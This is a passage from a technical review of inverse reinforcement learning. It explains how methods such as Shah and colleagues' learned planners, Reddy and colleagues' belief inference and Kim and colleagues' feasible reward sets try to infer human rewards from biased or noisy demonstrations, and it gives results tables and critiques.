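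This is good evidence that false beliefs can ruin reward inference and that correcting for them can repair it. It is weaker evidence about real people, because the simulated person chose actions in the way the algorithm assumed and held exactly the same beliefs in every task. The unknown rewards were also on the same grid as the known ones, so the algorithm never had to infer what the person believed about unfamiliar places.

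The algorithm can learn from demonstrations without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the person's actual beliefs too difficult to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison with a method that learns beliefs and rewards together, and the published paper includes one, using a method adapted from a 2016 algorithm by Michael Herman and colleagues. That method did better than acting at random but much worse than learning the beliefs before the rewards.

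Gong and Zhang (2020) had more success without known rewards in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, where they used a person's ratings of a robot's behaviour. Their simulated person believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. The error in the inferred reward was 12.2 (0 is perfect) when their method learned the person's rewards and beliefs together, and 26.7 when it assumed that the person knew the real dynamics. In the second case, the method inferred the opposite of the person's preferences. But the simulated ratings came from the same kind of model that the method used to interpret them, and Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and beliefs can fit the same ratings.

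### The Lunar Lander study

To test whether real people act as though they hold consistent false beliefs, Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people to play the video game *Lunar Lander*. Players fire a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, each defining a task with a known reward. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

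The researchers described the participants' beliefs using seven settings of the game's physics, such as engine power and game speed. They drew 100 random combinations and used the algorithm to find which ones best explained the unassisted play. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. Participants played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, with weaker forces and gentler motion. They seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed.

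When a participant pressed a key, the assistance system used the learned beliefs to predict their intended next state, meaning where they expected the craft to be a moment later. It then carried out the action that would actually bring the craft closest to that state. In the cart example, the system would respond to a press of the red button by pressing green. This form of help requires no reward function, because it doesn't depend on why the person wants to reach that state.

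With assistance, participants landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and participants took 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which let them steady its flight. They also felt more in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

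The study tested assistance rather than reward inference. The system inferred where participants wanted to be in the next instant, with the same nine landing sites as in the training data. The study did not use the learned beliefs to recover an unknown reward from a real person. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested adding a different objective, such as hovering, which would have come closer to testing reward inference.

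The algorithm also may not have found what participants really believed. Reddy and colleagues note that nobody can directly check a real person's beliefs about the dynamics, and they take the success of the assistance as a sign that the algorithm learned those beliefs accurately. But the study compared this assistance only with no assistance, and a slower craft may be easier for anyone to land, whatever they believe about its physics.

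Slow reactions could produce the same behaviour as a false belief, since a player who understands the game perfectly but responds a fraction of a second late might also play as if it ran more slowly. The paper also allows that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The cause hardly matters for assistance in the same game, but it could matter a great deal for reward inference on other tasks. In a game without time pressure, for example, a false belief about gravity would persist, but a delay in reacting would no longer hurt the player's performance.

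The method also assumes that beliefs don't change while the person plays, which is separate from whether they stay fixed across tasks. The survey answers provide some support for this, since participants playing without assistance tended to disagree that they had improved over time (3.08 out of 7). Beliefs were also similar from person to person. The researchers assisted each participant using a model trained on earlier participants' play, and later confirmed that the participant's own play led to the same model.

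The method also assumes that people are pursuing the known reward. Participants said they understood how to complete the task (6.42 out of 7), so they probably shared the goal of landing between the flags. But the reward function also penalised speed and tilt, which players might care about only because they affect whether the landing is safe. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how to get a person to pursue a specified reward outside a game.

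In both continuous experiments, Reddy and colleagues described beliefs with only a few numbers and chose in advance what those numbers could represent. They expected richer models of belief to need better safeguards against wrong explanations than extra tasks and the restriction to reachable outcomes.

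## Learning the whole planner from tasks with known rewards

A learner can find out how often a person errs by measuring β, and what the person thinks their actions do by learning their believed dynamics. In both cases the researchers choose the kind of mistake in advance, and they may choose the wrong kind. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep and still finishes late. A learner that can explain mistakes only as impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

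To avoid such guesses, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner D with a neural network, without specifying any bias beforehand. Their Algorithm 1 learns it from tasks with known rewards, while a second algorithm does without known rewards but relies on the person being close to optimal.

### The two assumptions

Algorithm 1's first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This is hard to state exactly because a planner can be any function of the world model and the reward, so "walk left in this grid and right in that one" technically counts as a single planner for both. Rohin Shah told AXRP that he could not define the assumption formally, but he meant that some reasonably simple planner accounts for the behaviour in all the environments. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, since past observations can't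 strictly rule out that the sun will go out tomorrow. The code implements the assumption by using the same neural network for all tasks. Neural networks tend to favour simple functions, and the researchers also added a small penalty on large weights.

The second assumption is that the learner knows which reward the demonstrator is pursuing on some of the tasks. This removes most of the explanations behind Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. As in the earlier example with coins, behaviour on the known tasks can rule out planners that minimise reward or ignore it. But a planner that maximises reward on every known task and minimises it on all the others would still fit the known behaviour, and only the preference for a simple planner counts against it.

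### A neural network shaped like a planning algorithm

A general-purpose neural network would need a great deal of data to discover what planning is. Shah and colleagues instead used a *value iteration network*, a design from Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*. Its structure copies value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy. The method first works out how much each state is worth with one move left, then uses those values to work out what each is worth with two moves left, and so on:

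Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′)]

Here Vₙ(s) is the value of state s with n moves left, and γ and P are the discount factor and the transition probabilities. In the row of four squares, under the book reward and with no discounting, two rounds give these values:

| Moves left | Bakery | Doorstep | Pavement | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

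After one round of value iteration, the best move from the doorstep is left, to the bakery. After two rounds, the best move is right, because the pavement is worth 3 to someone who still has one move left. The myopic person from the earlier example plans as if value iteration stopped after the first round.

Tamar and colleagues noticed that each round has the same form as a step in the networks that recognise images. These networks slide a small window of weights across a picture and compute a weighted sum at every position. In a value iteration network, the picture is a map of the rewards and current values. Each action has its own window, whose weights stand for the chances of ending up on each nearby square. The network keeps the highest result for each square (the "max" in the formula) and repeats the step a fixed number of times. Finally, it turns the action values into probabilities.

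The network learns the weights from examples of behaviour, so it can learn a biased planner as well as a good one. Suppose a step up succeeds 80 per cent of the time and slips left or right 10 per cent of the time each. An accurate window for "up" would have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Someone who underrates the chance of slipping might plan with 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the network can represent this too. So it could learn the false beliefs that Reddy and colleagues studied, provided those beliefs are the same everywhere.

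Tamar and colleagues trained the network on optimal behaviour in 16-by-16 grids with obstacles. It reached the goal on 99.3 per cent of unseen maps, compared with 87.6 per cent for a more ordinary image network.

The design has two weaknesses that matter for reward inference. First, it uses the same windows on every square, even though walls block steps from only some squares. The network learns to compensate by treating walls as places with a very negative reward. Second, with small windows, each round carries information about a reward only about one square further. Tamar and colleagues used 20 rounds for some of their 16-by-16 grids, but Shah and colleagues used 10 rounds on 14-by-14 grids. Shah told AXRP that he thought this was too few to reproduce value iteration exactly. Because the network was learning so poorly, he at one point worked out the ideal weights by hand and found that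 the original design could not represent an optimal planner for his grids. Adding a layer to the reward-processing part made the learned version much better.

### How Algorithm 1 works

Write the network as f, with adjustable weights θ. It has the same inputs and output as the planner D. Shah and colleagues measure how badly it fits the demonstrator's choices with the same sum as in inverse soft Q-learning:

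loss = −Σ log f(a | s; w, r, θ)

Algorithm 1 reduces this loss twice, adjusting something different each time:

1. On the known-reward tasks, hold the rewards fixed and adjust θ until the network reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Freeze θ. On each new task, start from a guessed reward for every square and adjust the guess until the frozen network reproduces the behaviour seen there.

Both steps use gradient descent, which calculates how slightly increasing each number would change the loss, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it. The planner therefore has to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its inputs or weights have calculable effects on its output. The second step resembles a technique for examining image classifiers, in which researchers keep the network fixed and alter the picture until the network responds strongly to it.

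As an example of the second step, suppose the network has learned from known tasks that a person looks one move ahead and follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. The person's true reward on a new task is the book reward. They step left from the doorstep 58 per cent of the time and right from the pavement 91 per cent of the time. The algorithm starts with every square worth 0, so the network predicts 33 per cent for both moves. Raising the values of the bakery and the library improves both predictions, and the library's value rises faster because its prediction is further off. The predictions match the person's behaviour once the bakery is worth 1 more than the doorstep and the library 3 more than the pavement. The algorithm therefore infers that the person values the library most, even though most of their steps from the doorstep lead away from it.

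Algorithm 1 gives a single reward function for each new task. Unlike a Bayesian learner, it doesn't indicate how many other reward functions would have explained the behaviour equally well.

### The simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the method on random 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and walls covered at most half of each grid. A demonstrator could stay put or move in one of four directions, but a move sometimes slipped sideways. The learner saw the demonstrator's complete policy on 8,000 grids. It knew the rewards on 7,000 of them and had to infer those on the remaining 1,000. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

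They used six kinds of demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | How it plans | What it tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Maximises expected reward | Takes the best route, allowing for slips |
| Naive discounter | Overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't expect to do so later | Sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way |
| Sophisticated discounter | Overvalues immediate rewards and knows that it will do so later | Takes a longer, riskier route to avoid the small reward |
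| Myopic | Looks only a few moves ahead | Goes to a nearby reward and never considers the largest |
| Overconfident | Underrates the chance of slipping | Takes the shortest path, close to squares with penalties |
| Underconfident | Overrates the chance of slipping | Makes a long detour around the penalties |

The two discounters come from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). They discount *hyperbolically*, multiplying a reward d steps away by 1 / (1 + kd), where k sets how impatient they are. With k at 1 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more to them than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). On day 30, they would rather have the $100, because waiting a day halves the value of the $110 to $55. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain routes like those of the two discounters, on a map with a doughnut shop near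 the route to a vegetarian café. People gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, so the two models at least match how people explain each other's behaviour.

Each of the six also had a noisy version. The noise-free versions always took an action that was best according to their own, possibly biased, calculation. The noisy versions chose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to the same calculation.

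### Measuring the inferred reward

The researchers scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much true reward the resulting policy collected. *Percent reward* is this amount as a percentage of the most that any policy could collect. In the row of four squares, someone with the book reward who starts on the doorstep can collect at most 3 in two moves. A learner that wrongly infers the bread reward would go to the bakery and wait there, which collects 2 under the book reward and scores 67 per cent. On the test grids, a random reward function would score about 0 on average, because the true rewards were as likely to be negative as positive.

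Shah told AXRP that the measure mostly reflected whether the learner had found the square with the highest reward, with some credit for rewards along the way. A learner could get the other squares badly wrong and still score well.

Shah and colleagues compared Algorithm 1 with two versions that assumed a planner instead of learning it. They trained the same kind of network on simulated behaviour, from an optimal demonstrator in one version and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the other, then used it to infer the rewards of all twelve demonstrators. Any difference in the scores should therefore come from the model of the person, not the network. The table shows percent reward for each demonstrator.

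| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 |
| Boltzmann (optimal with noise) | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 |
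| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** |

### Where learning the planner helped

Algorithm 1 had the highest average and never scored below 79 per cent. Where one of the assumptions was exactly right, learning the planner worked about as well as assuming it, scoring 86.9 against 87.3 on the optimal demonstrator and 91.4 against 90.7 on the Boltzmann one.

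Algorithm 1 improved most over assumed optimality when the demonstrators were noisy. A learner that assumes perfect choices has to treat random slips as deliberate, and its score fell to 8.5 per cent for the Boltzmann demonstrator and 7.0 per cent for the noisy overconfident one. Compared with assumed Boltzmann rationality, Algorithm 1 gained most on the two noisy discounters, by 21 and 24 percentage points. These demonstrators make random errors and have a consistent bias towards nearby rewards, which a Boltzmann model tends to wrongly treat as a preference.

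The method did worst on overconfident demonstrators. It scored 5 points less than assuming optimality on the noise-free version and 5 points less than assuming Boltzmann rationality on the noisy one. This is surprising because overconfidence only slightly changes the weights in the network's windows, so it ought to be easy to learn. Shah told AXRP that he wasn't sure the network had enough layers to represent this bias exactly. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality did so well on noise-free demonstrators in general because it identifies the best square as long as the demonstrator ends up there, however odd the route. On these grids, that is nearly all the learner needs to know.

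The averages overstate the value of learning the whole planner. Assuming optimality beat assuming Boltzmann rationality on every noise-free demonstrator and lost to it on every noisy one. A learner could therefore use the known-reward tasks only to find out whether the demonstrator is noisy, and then pick the matching assumption. On this benchmark it would have averaged 85.7 per cent, 3.8 points below Algorithm 1. Nearly all of that difference comes from the two noisy discounters. On the other ten demonstrators, the two methods scored about the same on average.

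### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed by the loss we incur" from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. To measure this loss, they replaced the network with value iteration, using the smoothed maximum from the soft Bellman equation so that they could still use gradient descent. On the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9 per cent.

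That comparison can show only a disadvantage of learning the planner, since an optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn. The paper's appendix also gives the exact planner's scores for the other eleven demonstrators, and these support a narrower conclusion. The next table shows percent reward averaged separately over the noise-free and noisy demonstrators.

| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
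|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

The exact planner did best on all six noise-free demonstrators, including the five biased ones, where it beat Algorithm 1 by 5 to 15 points. But it scored only 8.7 per cent on both the Boltzmann and the noisy overconfident demonstrators, and about 48 per cent on each of the noisy discounters. Across all twelve demonstrators, it averaged nearly 18 points less than Algorithm 1.

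The network's approximation of planning explains little of these failures. The researchers used the same exact planner for every demonstrator, and on the noisy ones it scored close to the network that assumed optimality. Both seem to fail because they assume the person chooses almost perfectly. Comparing the two suggests that the approximation lowers the score by about 9 points when the assumption of optimality is nearly right, and by less than 1 point when it is badly wrong.

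So the paper's conclusion holds for people who consistently do what seems best to them, at least if their biases are as mild as the simulated ones. For them, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person beats a learned planner, and the learner hardly needs tasks with known rewards. The conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy demonstrators, for whom the wrong model did far more damage than the approximation did. Real people are noisy too, as they were in the hurried demonstrations that Ghosal and colleagues collected.

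The natural comparison for Algorithm 1 on noisy demonstrators is an exact Boltzmann planner, but Shah and colleagues did not report results for one. Shah told AXRP that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network. An exact planner with a β measured on the known-reward tasks might match Algorithm 1 on many of these demonstrators, though it would still treat a discounter's temptation as noise. The benchmark also lacks exact models of the individual biases, such as those that Evans and colleagues wrote for their discounters. Without them, we can't tell how much a learner would gain from knowing exactly which bias a person has. Shah and colleagues argue for combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

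The appendix also illustrates Christiano's point that predicting people and understanding what they want are different problems. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method's planner and inferred reward predicted what the demonstrator would do. For the optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 1 predicted 62.0 per cent of actions correctly and the exact planner only 25.7 per cent, so a researcher choosing between them by their predictions would have picked Algorithm 1, even though the exact planner had inferred much better rewards. High accuracy is hard to achieve in this test because several actions often tie for best.

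### From simulated demonstrators to people

The test favored the method because the researchers created every bias by modifying value iteration, which the network's structure copies. A person who navigates by habit, or by a rule of thumb such as following the wall, may not plan in a way that resembles value iteration. The results therefore show that the network can learn biases in planners similar to its own design, though it had trouble with overconfident demonstrators even in this test.

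The method also used far more data than a person could supply. A complete policy specifies what the demonstrator would do on every open square. Each grid had at least 98 open squares, so the 7,000 tasks with known rewards contained at least 686,000 choices. By comparison, each participant in Ghosal and colleagues' study gave 25 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues note that their algorithms could easily learn from individual routes, but they tested only complete policies. They used simulation partly because large datasets are hard to collect from people.

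They expected the method to improve as researchers developed better differentiable planners, and such planners now exist. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that even on 15-by-15 mazes, the original network never reached the goal when the shortest path was longer than 30 moves. Their version uses the map to compute a separate set of windows for each square, so it can represent that walls block movement. It also plans for up to 5,000 rounds. On 100-by-100 mazes with shortest paths of 600 to 1,200 moves, it reached the goal 99.6 per cent of the time, while the original network always failed.

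This removes the two weaknesses that probably hurt Algorithm 1 most, but Wang and colleagues did not test reward inference. They trained their network on shortest paths to a single goal, using a method that needs to know the length of each path. It isn't obvious what length to use for a demonstrator who sets out for one reward and stops at another. The second step of Algorithm 1 would also have to trace the effect of each guessed reward through thousands of layers. Another remedy is to do without a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did this in *Supervised Reward Inference* and came close to the maximum score on the same grids.

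## Estimating planner and rewards together, without known rewards

Joint estimation fits the planner and the rewards together from behaviour alone, so it can be used when the observer isn't certain of the person's reward on any task. Evans and colleagues did this within a hand-written family of biases, inferring preferences, false beliefs and impatience at once. In their Algorithm 2, Shah and colleagues tried it without listing biases in advance, using the same neural network as in Algorithm 1.

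In place of known rewards, Algorithm 2 relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

### How Algorithm 2 works

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate random grids and rewards, and compute how an optimal agent would behave on them.
2. Train the network to imitate this simulated agent.
3. Freeze the network and infer a first reward function for each of the real demonstrator's tasks.
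4. Unfreeze the network and adjust its weights and all the rewards together, to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour as closely as possible.

Stopping after the third step would mean assuming that the person is optimal. The fourth step lets the planner depart from optimality where that helps explain what the person did. The quantity this step minimises has no term for optimality, so the assumption affects the result only by setting where the search starts.

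For example, suppose the planner has a single adjustable number, k, and the log-odds that a person takes a loaf instead of a book are k × u, where u is how much more the loaf is worth to them. If the observed log-odds are 2, any k and u whose product is 2 will fit, including 1 and 2, or −1 and −2. Gradient descent on both numbers, starting with k at 1 and u at 0, leads to a k of about 1.6 and a u of about 1.25. If k starts at −1 instead, the search ends at about −1.6 and −1.25, which describes someone who prefers the book but usually takes the loaf. Both answers fit perfectly, so the starting value of k determines which one the search finds.

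The strength of an assumption expressed this way is hard to control. As Filan pointed out to Shah on AXRP, it depends on how long training lasts and how large the steps are. He suggested an explicit penalty for moving away from an optimal planner:

loss + λ Σ (θ − θ_opt)²

θ_opt holds the weights of a network that plans optimally, and λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the learned weights θ near θ_opt. The penalty amounts to a Bayesian prior centred on the optimal planner. Shah replied that the starting point was the first approach that had occurred to him, and agreed that the penalty seemed better. It would still be crude, because a small change to one weight may alter every decision while a large change to another alters none. Penalising differences in behaviour on simulated tasks would be more direct.

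*Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, which lists consequences of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, claims that regularisation (penalties of this general kind) cannot make IRL work and that learning human preferences takes at least some labelled examples. The claim about regularisation is right for a penalty that only favours simple planners, since a planner that minimises reward is as simple as one that maximises it. Filan's penalty favours planners that succeed, which adds a judgement about people that the learner could not have got from their behaviour. This penalty can resolve the ambiguity, but how well it does so depends on how accurate that judgement is.

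### Removing the starting point

Shah and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by leaving out the first three steps. They also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards in turn instead of together. The table shows percent reward, averaged over the same twelve demonstrators.

| | With the optimal starting point | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards adjusted together | 86.4 | 2.6 |
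| Planner and rewards adjusted in turn | 85.0 | −3.9 |

A random reward function would score about 0, so without the starting point the algorithm learned essentially nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. The inferred rewards were pretty arbitrary, as Shah told Filan, and not cleanly reversed as in the example with the loaf. If half the runs had reversed the rewards, their scores would have varied between strongly positive and strongly negative, but the margin of error is at most 4.5 points for any demonstrator.

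Without the starting point, joint training scored exactly 2.6, with a margin of 3.7, on all twelve demonstrators. This is suspicious, because identical scores would be very unlikely if the inferred rewards depended on the behaviour at all. Training may have left the rewards at their initial values, or the researchers may have recorded one result twelve times. The paper does not comment on the repeated scores. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because the alternating version's scores, which vary from −8.7 to −0.8, are just as bad.

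The main result also has a discrepancy. The paper's text gives Algorithm 2 a score of 86.2 per cent on the optimal demonstrator, but in the full results that is the score of the alternating version. Algorithm 2 as defined, which adjusts everything together, scored 88.5 per cent. This puts it above Algorithm 1, which scored 86.9 per cent, rather than below it, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

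### Good predictions from a meaningless reward

The prediction test with moved walls gave a very different order. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly (%) | Percent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, no starting point | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| Algorithm 2 | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Alternating training, no starting point | 63.0 | −4.2 |
| Alternating training, with starting point | 62.8 | 86.2 |
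| Algorithm 1 | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Exact planner | 25.7 | 98.1 |

Joint training without the starting point predicted best for all twelve demonstrators. Even if we set that row aside because of the repeated scores, the alternating version without a starting point predicted slightly better than Algorithm 1, although it used a reward that was worse than useless.

This can happen because training adjusts the planner and the reward only to improve their combined predictions. The reward can be wrong as long as the planner compensates for it. For example, a learner that models the bread lover as minimising the reversed reward will still predict the person's detour if someone builds a wall across the doorstep and opens a path around it. New maps don't expose the error, because the same planner is still using the same reward. The error appears only when a different planner uses the reward, as the optimal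 planner does when percent reward is measured.

Removing the optimal-planner initialisation probably improved the predictions and made the inferred rewards much worse for the same reason. Without it, the network could encode rewards in whatever way best fitted the behaviour, whereas a planner that starts out optimal already favours high reward values.

A developer therefore cannot rely on predictive accuracy to choose between joint methods, tune one, or decide when to stop training it. A few tasks with known rewards would provide a real test, even for a method that does not learn from them.

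### What the known rewards add

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. The next table compares the two algorithms by percent reward. For each demonstrator, it also gives the better score of two networks, one that assumed an optimal person and one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational person.

| Demonstrator | Better fixed assumption | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 1 |
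|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 88.5 | 86.7 |
| Boltzmann | 90.7 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Noisy naive | 77.3 | 75.8 | 98.5 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 74.5 | 77.0 | 98.8 |
| Noisy myopic | 90.8 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| Noisy overconfident | 84.1 | 86.3 | 79.2 |
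| Noisy underconfident | 91.3 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| **Average** | **85.7** | **86.4** | **89.5** |

Algorithm 1's lead comes entirely from the two noisy discounters, where known rewards added more than 20 points. On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead, by 88.4 to 87.7 on average, and clearly better on both overconfident ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to its training on simulated optimal behaviour, which Algorithm 1 doesn't get. A learner could combine the two methods by starting from an optimal planner and then correcting it on tasks with known rewards, but they did not report such a combination.

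Algorithm 2 always scored within 2.5 points of the better fixed assumption. It seems to have detected whether each demonstrator was noisy, which is useful when nobody knows in advance. Joint training raised the score on the Boltzmann demonstrator from 8.5 under the assumption of optimality to 91.3, but it raised the average on the six noise-free demonstrators only from 86.6 to 87.0. These results show little sign that it learned any systematic bias, which was the aim.

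The grid with the bakery and the library suggests why. The myopic person with the book reward steps left from the doorstep and right from the pavement. An optimal planner behaves identically from every starting square if the bakery is worth 2 and the library 3, because collecting the bakery's reward on two moves gives 4, while reaching the library on the second move gives only 3. Algorithm 2 begins with an optimal planner and looks for rewards that fit, so it can arrive at these values and explain the behavior without myopia. More grids may not help, since the rewards can be adjusted separately for each one. Algorithm 1 cannot adjust the rewards on its training tasks. Given that the library is worth 3 and the bakery 1, it can explain the step to the left only by changing the planner.

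Joint estimation can treat a temptation as part of the reward in the same way, which would explain the results for the discounters. It can reveal a bias only if the bias produces behaviour that no reward can explain.

The two algorithms also need different data. Algorithm 1 needed 7,000 complete policies from the demonstrator with known rewards. Algorithm 2 used 8,000 policies without known rewards and another 7,000 from a simulated agent, which took only computing time to produce. However, Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the benchmark hardly tests this because every demonstrator in it was reasonably competent. If a person's usual choices were far from optimal, Algorithm 1 could in principle learn that, while Algorithm 2 would start from a wrong assumption and its predictions would not reveal the error. Schwarzer and colleagues hold that any method that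 uses only behaviour will depend on strong assumptions of this kind, and they regard tasks with known rewards as the pragmatic solution.

### Comparing several people

If several people pursue the same reward, their disagreements might show which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models each person i as Boltzmann-rational with their own coefficient βᵢ, and as acting on the shared reward plus a personal error εᵢ. The method fits the shared reward, the errors and the coefficients together, and gives more weight to people whose choices are less erratic.

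Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the probability of the behaviour under this model, but that other rewards do too. For example, adding 1 to the shared value of bread and subtracting 1 from everyone's personal error leaves all the predictions unchanged. The method is therefore better at detecting mistakes that differ between people than mistakes they share. Suppose three equally reliable people all overvalue bread by 4. If the estimates of the shared reward and the errors start at zero and move at the same rate, the update rule adds 3 of the 4 to the shared reward and only 1 to each personal error. A bias common to most of humanity would therefore be hard to distinguish from a human value.

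### Declaring how much each person loses

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that people are near optimal with an upper limit, ε, on how much reward each person loses by not behaving optimally. Each person has their own ε. The method needs no model of the planner because ε doesn't describe how people make mistakes.

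The method represents behaviour by d, the share of time a person spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's reward is then r · d, the reward for each action multiplied by its share and summed. The loss under a reward function r is

loss(r, d) = (highest r · d′ that any policy could achieve) − r · d

The learner keeps every reward r for which each person's loss is within their declared limit, rather than picking a single r. Kim and colleagues call this the *feasible reward set*. They require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, because a limit of 0.1 is meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. All the conditions are linear in r and a set of auxiliary state values, so standard linear programming can search the set.

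Suppose a person can take a book or a loaf, and takes the book 90 per cent of the time. Their true reward is 1 for the book and 0 for the loaf, so they lose 0.1. The result depends on the limit that someone declares for them:

| Declared limit | Rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | All of them |
| 0.1 | The book is better by any amount, or the loaf is better by at most 0.11 |
| 0.05 | The book is better by at most 0.5, or the loaf is better by at most 0.06 |
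| 0 | The two are worth exactly the same |

With an accurate limit, the method rules out the hypothesis that the person loves bread and keeps choosing badly, because they would then lose 0.9. If the limit is too high, the method rules out nothing, and if it is too low, the method excludes the true hypothesis. The guarantees that Kim and colleagues prove assume that the limit is not too low.

Adding a person never enlarges the feasible set, and shrinks it exactly when some remaining reward implies that the person loses more than their declared limit. Someone who performs badly, and whose declared limit is high enough to reflect that, may add no information but does no harm. Such people can distort the result of a Boltzmann model. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which one person nearly always chooses the best option and a crowd of others always choose a worse one. Fitting a shared reward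 to all the choices, with each person's β fixed in advance, favours the worse option if the crowd is large enough. The crowd doesn't change the feasible set, because its members' limits are too high to exclude any reward.

The paper measures error by the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward left in the set. In the example with a limit of 0.1, this is 0.11. The first guarantee is that

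error ≤ distance from optimal behaviour + declared limit

where distance is the total difference in the shares of time, and the behaviour can be that of one person or any weighted average of several. In the example, the shares differ by 0.1 for the book and 0.1 for the loaf, so the bound is 0.3. This guarantee is useful only if people are nearly optimal, at least on average.

The second guarantee doesn't require anyone to behave nearly optimally. It bounds the error by δ if, for each seriously wrong reward, at least one person's behaviour shows that it is wrong. That person's loss must be within δ of their declared limit under some correct reward, and switching from that reward to the wrong one must widen the gap between optimal behaviour and theirs. Their loss under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit, which rules that reward out.

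This works only if the declared limits are nearly exact for the people who do the exposing. To know that someone loses 0.1 and not 0.3, an observer would normally need to know what that person was trying to achieve. The method therefore avoids a model of the planner but needs information that is easiest to get from tasks with known rewards. Even then, the observer must assume that the person's losses are similar in other tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unavailable and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while watching validation performance. But the results of Shah and colleagues show that predictive accuracy would be a poor measure of performance here.

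#### Choosing one reward from the set

A constant reward always belongs to the feasible set and has zero error by the paper's measure, because all behaviour is equally good under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators' average behaviour from a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. The baseline adds information about what counts as failure.

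They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each leading from one square to another. In one experiment, each new demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with 0.594 to 0.330 for a Boltzmann model. In a harder experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, a different one each time. The loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with 0.564 to 0.550 for the Boltzmann model. Combining demonstrators with limited knowledge can therefore reveal the reward even when each of them pursues it poorly.

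The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the Boltzmann model used a fixed β of 1 for everyone instead of estimating it. Kim and colleagues also declared the same limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, however many portals that person knew. It is encouraging that one rough figure was enough, but the experiments show little about how much knowing each person's limit would help.

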